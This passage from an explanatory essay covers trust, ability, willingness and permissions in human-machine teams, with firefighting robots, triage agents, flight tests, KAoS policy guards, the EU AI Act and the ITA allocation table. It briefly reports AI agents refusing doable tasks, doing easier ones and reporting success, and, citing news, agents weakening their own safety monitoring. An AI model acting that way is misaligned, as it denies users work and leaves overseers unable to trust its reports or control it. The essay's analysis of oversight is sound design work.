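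The weak point of this comparison is the ability column, because somebody has to fill that in too. If engineers colour it from their own impressions, the table compares their opinion with the pilots', and calling the pilots' mistrust "unjustified" only means that the engineers disagree. The pilots may know about failures that the engineers never heard about. Ability should therefore be measured in tests under conditions like those of the task, and the required level should depend on the stakes. A one per cent failure rate is acceptable for a robot that fetches tools but not for one that declares rooms empty.

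### When the machine has to judge the person

Machines sometimes need to judge people too, as when a search robot has to choose which rescuer to call. Jorge, Mehrotra and colleagues (2021), in *Trust should correspond to trustworthiness*, proposed a formal way to represent such judgements, and Centeio Jorge develops it in the dissertation. Trust is a belief about trustworthiness:

T(x, y, τ, ε) = Bₓ(TW(y, x, τ, ε))

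Here x is the party that trusts, y is the party it trusts, τ (tau) is the task, and ε (epsilon) is the environment. TW is how trustworthy y actually is towards x for that task in that environment, and Bₓ is x's belief about TW. When x is a machine, T is artificial trust. Trust is appropriate when x's belief is close to y's actual trustworthiness.

The party x also appears inside TW because some of the trusted party's qualities depend on who is trusting it. A firefighter is equally strong whichever robot calls for help, but may respond faster to a robot that has been right before.

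To turn this into a number, a designer has to choose which qualities count and how much. Centeio Jorge shows how with the three qualities of the Mayer model, each of which gets a weight that depends on the task and the environment:

trust = w₁ × believed ability + w₂ × believed benevolence + w₃ × believed integrity

Suppose a robot has scored two firefighters from 0 to 1 on ability, benevolence and integrity. Ana's scores are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4, and Ben's are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.9. For carrying a victim, the designer sets the weights at 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, which gives Ana 0.81 and Ben 0.54. For reporting which rooms the crew failed to search, honesty matters most, so the weights are 0.2, 0.1 and 0.7, which gives Ana 0.51 and Ben 0.78. The robot should call Ana for the first task and Ben for the second, even though its beliefs about them haven't changed.

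A serious drawback of a weighted sum is that a high score in one quality can make up for a total lack of another. Someone who can't make the report but has perfect scores otherwise would score 0.8, higher than Ben. The ITA table avoids this by treating ability, willingness and external factors as separate conditions that a performer must meet.

A team member's beliefs about trust can also include beliefs about how much a teammate trusts it. Centeio Jorge describes a car whose driver follows a computer's instructions, with the computer taking over in danger. When the computer advises against changing lanes, it has to estimate whether the driver will obey. That depends partly on how much the driver trusts the computer, so the computer has to estimate that trust too. If it finds that the driver trusts it too little, it can start giving reasons for its instructions, to bring the trust the driver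 seems to have into line with its estimate of its own trustworthiness. This works only if that estimate is accurate. If it is too high, the same procedure could lead the driver to trust the computer too much.

### Looking for cues in a supermarket game

A robot has to infer a human teammate's honesty and goodwill from behaviour. In *How should an AI trust its human teammates?*, Centeio Jorge, Jonker and Tielman (2024) looked for behaviour that could serve as evidence of these qualities. They recruited 54 people, largely through their own networks, to play a ten-minute online game.

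The game took place in a supermarket seen from above. Two software agents, X and Z, each asked for a product, and the player chose one of them to help, looked for the product and brought it back. The player could also falsely claim to have delivered it, or give up. A real delivery earned the player and the team 10 points each. A false claim also earned the player 10 points, but the team lost 5. If the player gave up, the player and the team each lost 5.

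The researchers divided the players at random into four groups, mainly to vary their behaviour. One group played the plain game. A second could see every product from any distance, which made the task easier. A third imagined being friends with agent X, which had a friendlier tone and the same colour as the player. The fourth imagined a temporary job that paid according to the player's own score, which gave them a reason to cheat. The researchers treated speed and number of moves as signs of ability, the share of deliveries that went to agent X as a sign of benevolence, and false claims and abandoned tasks as signs of low integrity. Afterwards the players rated themselves on all three qualities.

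Overall self-ratings were a fair guide to behaviour. They correlated at about 0.5 with the share of agent X's requests that a player fulfilled (95 per cent range 0.2 to 0.7), and at about 0.3 with the number of deliveries to X. The correlations for single qualities were weaker. Self-rated benevolence correlated at 0.3 with favouring agent X. Self-rated ability correlated at −0.2 with time per delivery, and self-rated integrity at 0.1 with honesty, but both ranges included zero. Some larger correlations in the study mean little because the measures overlap. For example, the share of X's requests that a player fulfilled correlated at 0.8 with the share of deliveries that went to X, but both count the same deliveries.

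Players who imagined a friendship rated their goodwill towards agent X at 4.6 out of 7, against 3.6 in the plain game, but about 60 per cent of deliveries went to X in both groups. Hardly anyone lied or gave up, even when they had a reason to, so the game provided almost no evidence about integrity. The players were on a call with the experimenter throughout and may have felt watched.

The most useful result came from a question about players' goals, which the researchers added after trying out the game on the first four players. The other 50 could give several answers. Thirty-nine wanted to collect as many products as possible, and 34 wanted to collect them as fast as possible. About half said they went for the easiest products, judging by the icon (26) or the distance (25). Only two aimed to help agent X. The players seem to have weighed effort against reward, with little thought for their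 relationship with the agents, so Centeio Jorge stopped trying to model benevolence and integrity and based ITA on competence and willingness.

That was a reasonable choice for ITA, though the game is weak evidence against benevolence as a factor in trust. Some players said they didn't regard the agents as teammates, and the game gave them little reason to, since the agents only placed orders. A ten-minute game also can't produce the loyalties of firefighters who have worked together for years. The experiment didn't test agents using artificial trust, either. The agents followed a script and formed no beliefs, and the researchers calculated the cues afterwards from the game's records.

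Even a better experiment couldn't fully check the machine's estimate of a person's trustworthiness, because nobody can measure the true value. Centeio Jorge suggests comparing the model with a simple baseline that trusts everyone equally. The ratings are useful only if a robot that rates each rescuer individually gets better results than one that rates them all the same.

Trust scores can also do harm. Centeio Jorge notes that people have good reason to fear being labelled untrustworthy, since they can lose opportunities as a result. A robot's error could easily become permanent. If the robot wrongly gives Ben a low score for carrying victims, it will stop calling him and never get the evidence that would correct the score. Rescuers should therefore be able to see and challenge their scores, and the robot should sometimes call people it has rated low, at least in exercises.

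### Can a machine be willing?

In ITA, willingness applies to machines as well as people. Centeio Jorge says the method treats both as "agents with intentions", able to choose among possible actions. The willingness entry covers everything other than ability that affects this choice, including benevolence, integrity and personal preference. Johnson and Bradshaw, by contrast, deny that machines have benevolence.

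There are good practical reasons to side with Johnson and Bradshaw on benevolence. If a delivery robot gives way to a child, the engineers who programmed it to stop are the ones being considerate. People who credit the robot with goodwill might expect it to be just as considerate in situations the engineers never thought of. Crediting it with goodwill could also blur responsibility, because if people blame an accident on an unwilling robot, they may overlook the company that set its priorities.

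But the willingness entry can be useful without any claim about a machine's inner life. It can record whether the machine will do the task when it is able to and nothing external prevents it. For many machines, such as a pressure cooker, the answer is always yes, and the entry is redundant. In the cooking example that accompanies the ITA table, all the unwillingness comes from the human, who is afraid of frying and dislikes peeling potatoes alone. The machine's only restriction is an external factor, a ban on holding a knife.

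A more complex robot might sometimes be rated "no" for willingness. Suppose the search robot's software gives a high priority to returning with plenty of charge. Sent to scan one last room, the robot turns back, although it has enough power and the officer has approved the scan. Recording a "no" for willingness alerts the designer that the robot may not do a task it is able and permitted to do. The designer could then change the priority in the software, whereas with a reluctant firefighter the designer would have to ask about the reasons and perhaps change the task.

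The entry for a present-day AI agent needs to cover more. An agent built on a language model may refuse a task it could do, stop halfway, or do an easier task instead and report success. Its behaviour can also depend on its role and how the request is worded. For example, an accounting agent might prepare a payment for a person to send but decline to send it itself. Most of this behaviour comes from training, and the team's designer often can't trace it to a line of code the way an engineer could with the robot's battery rule.

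A willingness score for such an agent should therefore be a measured rate. The designer can give the agent the same kind of task a hundred times, in the intended role and with varied wording, and count how often it makes a genuine attempt. Failed attempts lower the ability score, while refusals and shortcuts lower the willingness score. Inability and unwillingness are sometimes hard to tell apart, since an agent may describe a task as forbidden when it has merely failed at it. Rerunning the task with a more capable model, or with the difficult step already done, can help the designer tell which is the cause.

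Asking team members about their competence and willingness is less useful with AI agents than with people. Centeio Jorge recommends asking human teammates directly, and a firefighter who says "I'd rather not go up ladders" has given the designer valuable information. An AI agent will say it is happy to help in almost any conversation, so the designer has to check that statement against what the agent does. A test score is also limited evidence, because an agent may behave differently in real work.

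### Trust during a flight

People's trust can change within minutes, but a table entry stays the same until someone revises it. In *Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2025) tracked this trust through the phases of a flight. The Canadian company Ribbit, where five of the seven authors work, had fitted a two-seat light aeroplane with software that let it taxi, take off, cruise and land. Tests from 2021 to 2023 produced about 200 hours of data. A pilot on board or on the ground could take over at any time.

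Two test pilots and three engineers later reviewed cockpit videos and flight data and rated their trust in the software from 0 (none) to 1 (absolute). They also rated how much trust they needed at that moment to leave it in control. A pilot whose trust falls below this threshold takes over.

Much of the change was in the threshold. It was very low during taxiing, when the aircraft was slow and the risk small. It rose during the take-off run, as speed and vibration increased and the crew had more to monitor. The pilot's hand hovered over the switch that disengages the autopilot. The threshold fell once the aircraft was high enough to recover from an engine failure, and was highest during landing. Trust itself grew slowly during cruising flight, when the software always held its course more precisely than the test pilot and gave a smoother ride.

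The threshold could also rise for reasons unrelated to safety. The software braked and accelerated more gently than a human pilot would, and pilots sometimes lost patience with the slow pace and taxied by hand, even though the engineers saw the system as working as intended. This is an example of preference, which Johnson and Bradshaw added to the Mayer model. A designer who mistook it for mistrust might waste effort proving that the taxiing was safe.

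The ratings are weak measurements because nobody recorded trust during the flights. The five raters reconstructed it partly from the pilot's body language and from how often the pilot had switched the autopilot off, so the curves can't serve as independent evidence of why the pilot switched it off. The curves also show sample sequences from normal flights, so they don't show how far trust falls after a serious failure or how long it takes to recover. The differences between phases are still plausible enough to justify separate rows for taxiing, take-off, cruise and landing in a table for such an aircraft.

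People can mistrust a machine even when they know it performs well. On some flights the crew had to rock the aircraft at increasing speeds to measure how it responded. The pilots accepted larger and faster movements when they were flying than when the software was, although they knew that the software had finer control. The usual remedy for unjustified mistrust, more evidence of the software's accuracy, would have told them nothing new. Wang and colleagues suggest that the physical stress and the sense of not being in control lowered the pilots' trust. If so, a control that lets the pilot set the size of each movement might help more than further test results.

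## Deciding what the machine is allowed to do and when that changes

Test results and trust ratings inform the decision about what the machine is allowed to do, but they don't determine it. The designer also needs a way to record the machine's permissions separately from its abilities, and a plan for changing the permissions while the team is working.

### Four sets of actions

*Dimensions of Adjustable Autonomy and Mixed-Initiative Interaction* (Bradshaw, Feltovich and colleagues, 2004) describes a machine's autonomy with sets of actions. Possible actions are those that some team member could conceivably carry out in the current situation. Achievable actions are the possible ones that a particular machine is able to carry out, alone or with help. Permitted actions are those that the rules let it take, and obligatory actions are those that the rules require.

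The achievable set corresponds to self-sufficiency, and the permitted and obligatory sets to self-directedness. If A is the set of actions a robot can achieve alone and P is the set it is permitted to take, the robot can properly do only the actions in both sets, A ∩ P, without people. The table shows how this overlap changes for an invented search robot. Each row shows a change from the starting point, not from the row above.

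| Change | Achievable alone (A) | Permitted (P) | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Drive, scan, choose rooms | Drive, scan, open doors | Drive, scan |
| The service lets the robot choose rooms | Same | Drive, scan, open doors, choose rooms | Drive, scan, choose rooms |
| An officer forbids driving because the floor may collapse | Same | Scan, open doors | Scan |
| Engineers fit an arm | Drive, scan, choose rooms, open doors | Same | Drive, scan, open doors |

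In the two middle changes, people widen and then narrow the robot's permission while its capability stays fixed. The change that added the arm should worry a designer, because it activated a permission that had been harmless while the robot couldn't open doors. Nobody decided that a robot should open doors in a fire, where doing so can feed air to the flames. A software update can also give an AI agent the ability to do something it was already permitted to do, and this can happen overnight. It is therefore safer to permit only actions that the machine can already perform in tests, and to review the list of permitted actions after every upgrade.

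An obligation can limit a machine without forbidding any action. A robot that must scan every room it enters can no longer drive straight through. If its camera fails, it can't comply, so the designer has to decide beforehand whether it should stop or carry on and report the missed scan. Obligations can also conflict with prohibitions, as when a robot that must report every victim by radio, but may not transmit near a gas leak, finds a victim near one.

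The set of possible actions changes with the situation. If a staircase collapses, neither robots nor firefighters can reach the upper floor, even if the rules allow it.

### Enforcing the rules from outside the machine

KAoS, a policy system that Bradshaw and his colleagues developed first at Boeing and later at IHMC, keeps the rules for a robot's behavior outside the robot's own software. If engineers wrote the rules into that software, every change would need a programmer, and a fault could disable the rules along with everything else. A KAoS policy specifies whom it applies to, which action it covers and in what circumstances. It can permit the action, forbid it, require it, or waive an existing requirement.

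Suppose the robot's software tries to drive to room 12. A component on the robot's platform intercepts the command before it reaches the motors and passes it to a local checker, which KAoS calls a guard. The guard checks the command against the policies in force to decide whether it can go through. If one policy permits the action and another forbids it, the one with the higher priority takes precedence. If no policy mentions the action, a default applies, which the people in charge can set to allow or block such actions. An officer can close the east wing by adding a policy, which the system sends to the guards, without changing the robot's own code.

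This arrangement also works for machines from different makers, and for machines whose code the fire service has never seen. But a guard can control only what it can intercept and recognize. "Choosing a room" happens inside the robot's planning software and produces no command that a guard could block. The designer has to restate the rule in terms of a command the guard can intercept, for example that the robot may drive only to rooms on the officer's current list. Obligations are even harder to enforce, because a guard can stop a robot from leaving a room unscanned but can't improve a poor scan.

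### Grounds for withholding permission

It pays to write down the reason for each restriction, because the reason determines what evidence could lift it.

Safety is the most familiar reason for restricting what a machine may do. A robot that sometimes mistakes a window for a doorway should not drive alone above the ground floor, though better sensors or a safety barrier could make it safe to lift that restriction. The designer has to consider how often an error happens, how bad it would be, and whether anyone could undo it. Choosing the wrong room to search wastes only minutes if another crew is about to search the rest, but someone can die if the robot is alone.

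The law can forbid a machine from doing something its designer would allow. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, for instance, people generally have a right not to be subject to decisions with legal or similarly serious effects that a machine makes entirely alone. However well the machine performs in tests, a restriction of this kind ends only if the law changes or the task does, for example by giving a person a real part in the decision.

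Moral responsibility may be a reason to leave a decision to a person even where the law does not address it. For example, a service might have an officer choose the rooms so that a person is responsible for the choice. More accurate software does not affect this reason, though it may change how much information the officer gets.

Of the reasons for restricting a robot, lack of trust should be the easiest to remove. If officers doubt a robot that performs well, the service can let it choose rooms in exercises, with an officer checking each choice, and widen the permission as its record grows. Restrictions introduced out of caution tend to remain after the doubts have gone, so it helps to set a review date. Recording a moral objection as a lack of trust is also a mistake, because engineers could spend a year improving the robot's accuracy and the service would still refuse permission.

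### Meaningful human control and the duty of oversight

"Meaningful human control" is the usual name for what people must keep when a machine takes part in serious decisions. The term comes from the debate on autonomous weapons. *Team Design Patterns for Meaningful Human Control* (2025) quotes a 2023 appeal by the UN Secretary-General and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross: "Human control must be retained in life and death decisions."

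Van der Waa, Verdult and colleagues acknowledge in *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams* (2021) that no definition of meaningful human control is generally accepted. The most influential account, by the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, sets two conditions, tracking and tracing. Tracking means that the system responds to people's moral reasons. If it matters to the officer that children sleep upstairs, that should be able to change the order of the search. Tracing means that someone can follow the system's actions back to at least one person, among its designers or users, who properly understands what it does and what is morally at stake. A robot fails on tracing if the officer believes the manufacturer set the priorities, the manufacturer believes the officer did, and neither has looked at them.

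A NATO research group's more practical standard is that people must be able to make informed choices in time to influence the system. By that standard, an officer with a stop button lacks meaningful control if they don't know what is happening in the building, or if they see everything ten seconds late.

Neither version requires a person to approve each action. Van der Waa and colleagues accept that agents could act alone during an operation and still be under meaningful human control if the team's behaviour fits ethical guidelines, it fits human values, and people experience control, for example because they instructed the agents beforehand. They propose measuring all three. Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues (2025) later built a triage experiment around similar measures, which they call subjective, normative and moral control. It makes sense to measure these separately because someone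 can feel in control of a system that breaks the guidelines.

In the European Union, human oversight is also a legal duty. Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
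- stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse it
- stop the system safely

Another article requires organizations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes triaging emergency patients and prioritizing the dispatch of firefighters. A robot that searches one building is not obviously on that list, but it may come under the Act through product-safety law.

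The Act originally applied these duties to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest for the listed uses and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. A designer should take the date from the current consolidated text, not older guides. The date makes little difference to the design, since a machine ordered now may be in service for ten years.

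Article 14 requires that people be able to step in, but it does not specify how much a machine may do alone. Meeting this requirement depends as much on the interface and staffing as on the machine's permissions.

### Changing permissions during the work

Permissions that suit a machine in a quiet warehouse may be wrong once it gets busy. Researchers use the term variable autonomy for systems whose autonomy people or machines can adjust during operation. The research is scattered, and *Variable Autonomy through Responsible Robotics* (Reinmund, Salvini and colleagues, 2024) reviews 42 papers partly to put together a single definition. According to Verhagen and colleagues, a designer has to specify which part of the machine's autonomy changes, who changes it, and how, why and when.

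In their 2024 firefighting design, whether a decision is handed to the operator depends on its moral sensitivity, meaning how much it could affect people's welfare, rights or values. The robot estimates this from features such as the number of victims and the risk of collapse. The operator can also take a decision back at any time. Other designs could use other triggers, such as a weak radio link, a failed sensor, an overloaded operator, or a new phase of the job, like the landing of Ribbit's aircraft.

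Who may change a machine's permissions should depend on whether the change reduces or expands them. It is usually safe to let many people, and the machine itself, reduce them, and wise to let very few people expand them. A robot that could expand its own permissions whenever its software predicted a benefit would have no real limits. Reducing permissions can also be dangerous. A robot that stops in a narrow corridor to wait for instructions may block the firefighters' way out, so the designer has to choose a safe state for it to fall back to.

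The robot may fail to start a handover because it wrongly classes a sensitive decision as routine. The operator then has to notice the mistake without being asked. Verhagen and colleagues describe the possible outcomes with signal detection theory, a standard way of counting correct and incorrect responses. It is a hit when the operator takes back a sensitive decision that the robot had kept, a miss when the operator leaves it with the robot, and a false alarm when the operator takes back a routine decision.

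Suppose a robot keeps 100 decisions, 10 of which it should have passed to the operator. The operator takes back 8 of those 10 and another 24 that were routine. The hit rate is 80 per cent, but only 8 of the 32 interventions were needed, so what Verhagen and colleagues call the true discovery rate is 25 per cent.

An online focus group of five experts on meaningful human control, from engineering, law, human factors and computer science, discussed these measures. Two of them said that the hit rate matters for meaningful control but the true discovery rate doesn't, because a needless intervention still leaves a person in charge. This view underestimates the harm of false alarms in a fire. An operator who makes 24 needless interventions has less time to spot the sensitive decisions, which may lower the hit rate.

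All five experts agreed that misses caused by overload show a lack of meaningful control. One said the operator's capacity is then lower than their responsibility. They also wanted to know why an operator had missed something. If the display gave no sign that a decision was sensitive, responsibility may lie with the designer. They warned against judging control by a single outcome, since a person in full control can still make a bad decision.

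A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 shows how permissions and handovers can fail together. An Uber test car driving under computer control struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across the road. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, the car's software determined 1.3 seconds before impact that emergency braking was needed. Uber had disabled emergency braking under computer control to avoid erratic driving, and relied on the human operator to intervene. The company had a plausible reason to withhold this permission from the machine, but it gave the task to a person without building any way for the system to alert them.

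### Three ways to share triage decisions

Van der Waa and colleagues studied how the person in charge experiences such arrangements. Seven health professionals each spent about two hours sorting patients in a simulated pandemic, sending them to intensive care, to a general ward or home. Beds ran short, and patients got worse while they waited for a decision. After a round alone, each professional worked with three designs of a software agent, sorting a new set of 16 patients with each.

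In the advice design, the agent recommended a treatment and the human decided. In the shared design, the agent handled routine patients and referred cases that raised a moral choice to the human, such as when two people needed the last bed. The human could change this division. In the autonomous design, the agent decided everything, using values the human had entered in a questionnaire. The human could watch and ask for explanations but not intervene.

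The rules behind the last two designs show how hard it is to give a machine one's values in advance. Severe symptoms scored 3 points, average symptoms 2 and mild ones 1. The questionnaire then let the professional favour patients by age, profession, gender and whether they had children. Each preference added 0.25 for patients who matched it and subtracted 0.25 for those who didn't. Patients who scored 2.5 or more went to intensive care, and those who scored from 1.5 up to 2.5 went to the ward. With all four preferences set, a severely ill patient who matched none of them would score 2 and go to the ward, while a patient with average symptoms who matched all four would score 3 and go to intensive care. Few doctors would knowingly give that instruction, but four preferences that each seem minor can add up to it.

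Five of the seven professionals ranked the advice design first, mainly because it gave them complete control over the decisions. Six liked the autonomous design least, and the seventh favoured it only if the human could overrule the agent. None felt that filling in the questionnaire had given them control, even when they noticed the agent following their answers. The lack of any override would also make the autonomous design hard to reconcile with Article 14.

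With the shared design, five of the seven professionals found it difficult to keep an overview, because the agent could fill a bed they were counting on for one of their own patients. They felt they had to watch the agent's patients as well as their own. The other two relied on the agent and had more time for the hard cases. Handing over part of a job saves effort only if the parts are fairly independent or the person is willing to stop monitoring the part they handed over.

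The professionals felt responsible mainly for decisions they had made themselves. When asked whether they felt responsible for the patients' well-being, they reported an average agreement of 4.58 out of 5 with the advice design and 4.16 with the shared design, and they reported the least responsibility with the autonomous design. This is a problem for plans that hold a person accountable for a machine that acts alone, because that person may not feel accountable and so may not supervise it.

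Leaving the decision to humans did not guarantee independent judgement either. When the agent's advice differed from their own opinion, many of the professionals changed their minds. One said, "All those other doctors probably know best," but the advice came from ten people who were not medical experts. The agent's explanations might have helped, but the professionals rarely read them under time pressure. "If I read one explanation, I miss out on three other patients," another said.

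Seven people are too few to show how common these reactions are, and one of them missed the shared design because of a technical fault. The participants also tried the designs in the same order, so tiredness or practice may account for some of the differences. The interviews are better evidence of the kinds of problems to expect than of which design is best.

### Moving the threshold in a simulated fire

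The 2024 focus group discussed variable autonomy for firefighting but did not test it. Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2025) tested it in *Agent Allocation of Moral Decisions in Human-Agent Teams* with two simulated robots, Brutus and Titus, and 72 participants, whom they recruited from their university and personal contacts. Each participant supervised both robots, one after the other, as they searched 14 offices for victims. Each task lasted up to 15 minutes.

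The robots had to decide, for example, whether to put out a fire or evacuate a victim first, and whether to send firefighters in. To estimate how sensitive each decision was, the researchers asked 54 people to rate situations that they had developed with the Rotterdam fire brigade, and fitted a formula to the ratings for each type of decision. For sending in a firefighter to rescue a victim, the formula was:

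M = 6.47 − 0.050R − 1.91T − 0.48D

M is the predicted moral sensitivity, and R is the number of minutes before the building collapses. T is 1 if the temperature is below a safety threshold and 0 if it is above. D is 1 if the victim is close to the source of the fire and 0 if not. When the temperature is above the threshold, the victim is far from the source and 50 minutes are left, M is 6.47 − 2.5 = 3.97. With 20 minutes left, M is 5.47.

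The two robots used the same formulas and had the same skills, but the first passed a decision to the human if M was above 3.5 and the second only if M was above 5.0. In the example with 50 minutes left, the first robot would therefore ask the human and the second would decide for itself. With 20 minutes left, both would ask. The researchers chose thresholds on either side of 4.2, the point at which the people who rated the situations became uncomfortable with a machine deciding. This small change in permission greatly changed the division of work, with the first robot giving 70.62 per cent of the decisions to the human and the second 18.58 per cent.

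Only 38 of the 72 participants noticed that one robot made four out of five decisions itself and the other fewer than one in three. Of those 38, 22 preferred the robot that asked more often, 11 preferred the more independent one and 5 had no preference. Since nearly half of the participants missed such a large difference, a service can't count on its operators to notice when someone changes a permission setting. The display should show the current permissions and announce any change.

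Participants put more moral trust in the robot that asked more often, rating it 5.81 out of 7 on average, against 5.44 for the more independent robot. Their trust in the robots' competence did not differ significantly. They also overrode the more independent robot's allocations more often. The number of victims rescued did not differ significantly between the two robots, but most teams rescued everyone, so the game could hardly have shown a difference.

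Scores for meaningful human control were higher with the robot that asked more often. Verhagen and colleagues calculated them from five measures, including how well participants understood the robot and how responsible they felt, and the lowest measure determined the total. This method reflects the idea that an operator who feels responsible but doesn't understand the robot isn't in control. But the scoring explains part of the difference. Participants lost points with the more independent robot if they failed to take back a decision above 4.1. They couldn't lose points this way with the other robot, because it had already passed those decisions to them.

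The experiment also compared three kinds of explanation. Some participants saw only the robot's estimate of sensitivity, some also saw how much each feature had contributed to it, and some saw the possible good and bad consequences of each option. Those who saw the consequences took decisions back more often, especially when the more independent robot kept a decision rated above 4.1. The overall effect was small, but it came where it was needed, because only the operator can still catch a sensitive decision that the robot has kept. Most participants were 25 to 34 years old and they did not have to be firefighters, so professional crews might well want different thresholds.

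### Permissions for AI agents

The most common control on what an AI agent may do is an approval prompt. The agent proposes an action, such as running a command or changing a file, and waits for the user to approve it. Users can often turn on automatic approval for some or all actions, so they can change the same model's level of autonomy in a few seconds.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives unusually detailed figures on how people use these settings. The data come from Claude Code, the company's programming agent, and from other companies' use of its models, mostly between late 2025 and early 2026. By default, Claude Code users must approve each action. Users with fewer than 50 sessions switched to full automatic approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40 per cent.

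Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops. Anthropic interprets this as a change from approving every step to watching and stepping in when necessary. That is plausible, since a user who approves each action has little need to interrupt. But experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks, which go wrong more often, and those who reach 750 sessions are the ones who liked the product enough to stay. The figures don't measure whether the interruptions came in time.

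The longest 0.1 per cent of turns also grew, from at least about 25 minutes in autumn 2025 to more than 45 minutes by early January 2026, while the typical turn stayed at about 45 seconds. The growth was smooth, with no jumps when new models came out, which suggests that people were giving the agent more freedom for reasons besides its capability. Claude Code also stopped on its own, and on complex tasks it asked for clarification more often than users interrupted it. In a sample of these stops, 12 per cent were to request missing passwords or access and 11 per cent were to get approval before acting.

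Among other companies' agents, 80 per cent of actions appeared to have some safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required approval, and 73 per cent appeared to involve a person in some way. People were involved in 87 per cent of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67 per cent on highly complex ones, where approving each step takes longest. A Claude model classified the actions from limited context, and checks found that it sometimes misclassified actions as involving a person, so the true figures are probably lower.

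Anthropic argues that regulators should not require people to approve every action an agent takes, because this would create friction without necessarily making agents safer. The company sells agents and gains from less friction, but the triage experiment supports part of its case, because people given too many decisions stop reading. A designer can keep approval for the actions where it matters most. Only 0.8 per cent of the actions in Anthropic's data, such as sending an email to a customer, appeared irreversible. If that figure is roughly right, requiring approval only for irreversible actions would produce about 8 prompts in every 1,000 actions, few enough for a person to read each one.

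Whether such a rule holds depends on where it is enforced. An approval prompt built into the surrounding software works much like a KAoS guard, because the action can't go ahead until the user answers. An instruction to ask first works only if the agent understands and follows it. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) warns that agents with less oversight have more room to misread what users intend. According to *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, October 2026), OpenAI has described cases in which its agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. A general instruction to get a job done should therefore never count as permission to change the monitoring, and the agent should not hold the passwords needed to change it.

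## Combining ability, willingness and permission in one table

By this stage a designer has judged how well each team member does each task, whether they would choose to do it, and whether the rules let them. These judgments often conflict. A robot may be good at choosing rooms but barred from doing so, while the only officer with permission is too exhausted to want to do it. The ITA table combines the judgments for each task and shows which ways of sharing the work are still possible.

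### Three questions about three performers

Centeio Jorge and colleagues designed the table for a team of one human and one machine. Each atomic task has three possible performers: the human alone, the machine alone, and both jointly. The designer answers three yes-or-no questions about each performer: can they do the task, would they choose to do it, and do external factors, such as permissions and resources, let them do it?

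A performer is feasible only if all three answers are yes. For performer p and task t:

F(p, t) = C(p, t) ∧ W(p, t) ∧ E(p, t)

Here F stands for feasible, C for can, W for will and E for external factors, and ∧ means "and". A "no" on any of the three rules the performer out.

The joint performer needs its own answers, because they can't be inferred from the separate answers for the human and the machine. Ability and willingness both depend on the role, as with the firefighter who can carry one end of a beam but not the whole beam. Rules can also differ between acting alone and acting together. The fire service in the earlier example bars its robot from choosing rooms alone, but it could let the robot and the officer choose together.

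Thinking about the joint case also helps the designer decide how finely to divide the job. Centeio Jorge and colleagues advise splitting tasks until it is clear what the human alone, the machine alone and both jointly would each look like. If a firefighter steers the robot by remote control, "drive down the corridor" is too broad, because one designer might call it a human task and another a joint one. Splitting it into choosing the next movement and making that movement resolves the ambiguity. Either the firefighter or the robot can choose the movement, but only the robot can make it, because the firefighter isn't in the corridor.

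### From performers to team configurations

A team configuration is a way to share an atomic task. One human and one machine have five configurations, each of which depends on which performers are feasible. In the table, J stands for the joint performer.

| Team configuration | The paper's symbol | Feasible when |
|---|---|---|
| Human alone | H | F(H) |
| Human with machine support | H+ | F(H) ∧ F(J) |
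| Machine alone | M | F(M) |
| Machine with human support | M+ | F(M) ∧ F(J) |
| Both jointly | H+M | F(J) |

The two rules with "∧" are based on the assumption that if a human and a machine can do a task jointly, each can also support the other in it.

Centeio Jorge and colleagues call the last configuration "mandatory joint". The name can mislead, because the configuration is available for any task the pair can do together, including tasks that either could do alone. "Mandatory" means that both have to take part in this arrangement, even when the task itself doesn't require both.

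The rules also give the number of feasible configurations, which is h + m + j + hj + mj, where h, m and j are 1 if the human, the machine and the joint performer, respectively, are feasible, and 0 if not. For choosing rooms, the officer is feasible, the robot alone is not and the two together are, so the sum is 1 + 0 + 1 + 1 + 0 = 3. The officer can choose alone, with the robot's support or jointly with it. A task can have 0, 1, 2, 3 or 5 feasible configurations.

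### Making chips

In the ITA paper's example, a human and a kitchen robot make chips together. There are four tasks: washing, peeling, chopping and frying the potatoes. The robot isn't allowed to hold a knife. The human doesn't know how to fry, is afraid of getting burnt, and doesn't want to peel potatoes alone. Every other answer in the table below is yes, because the example mentions no other problems.

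| Task | Performer | Can | Will | External factors | Feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wash | Human | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| | Machine | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| | Both jointly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Peel | Human | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| | Machine | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| | Both jointly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chop | Human | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| | Machine | Yes | Yes | No | No |
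| | Both jointly | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Fry | Human | No | No | Yes | No |
| | Machine | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| | Both jointly | No | No | Yes | No |

Washing allows all five configurations. Peeling allows three: the machine alone, the machine with human support, and both jointly. Chopping allows only the human alone, and frying allows only the machine alone.

A team design consists of one configuration for each task. Centeio Jorge and colleagues don't count the possible designs, but the number follows from their rules. The constraints reduce it from 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 625 to 5 × 3 × 1 × 1 = 15.

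In all 15, the human chops alone and the robot fries alone. Neither could make chips without the other, so they have a hard interdependence over the whole job, although no single task requires them to work together. The designer can see this only by reading down the table. The team is also fragile at frying. If the robot's fryer breaks, that task has no feasible configuration and the total falls from 15 to 0.

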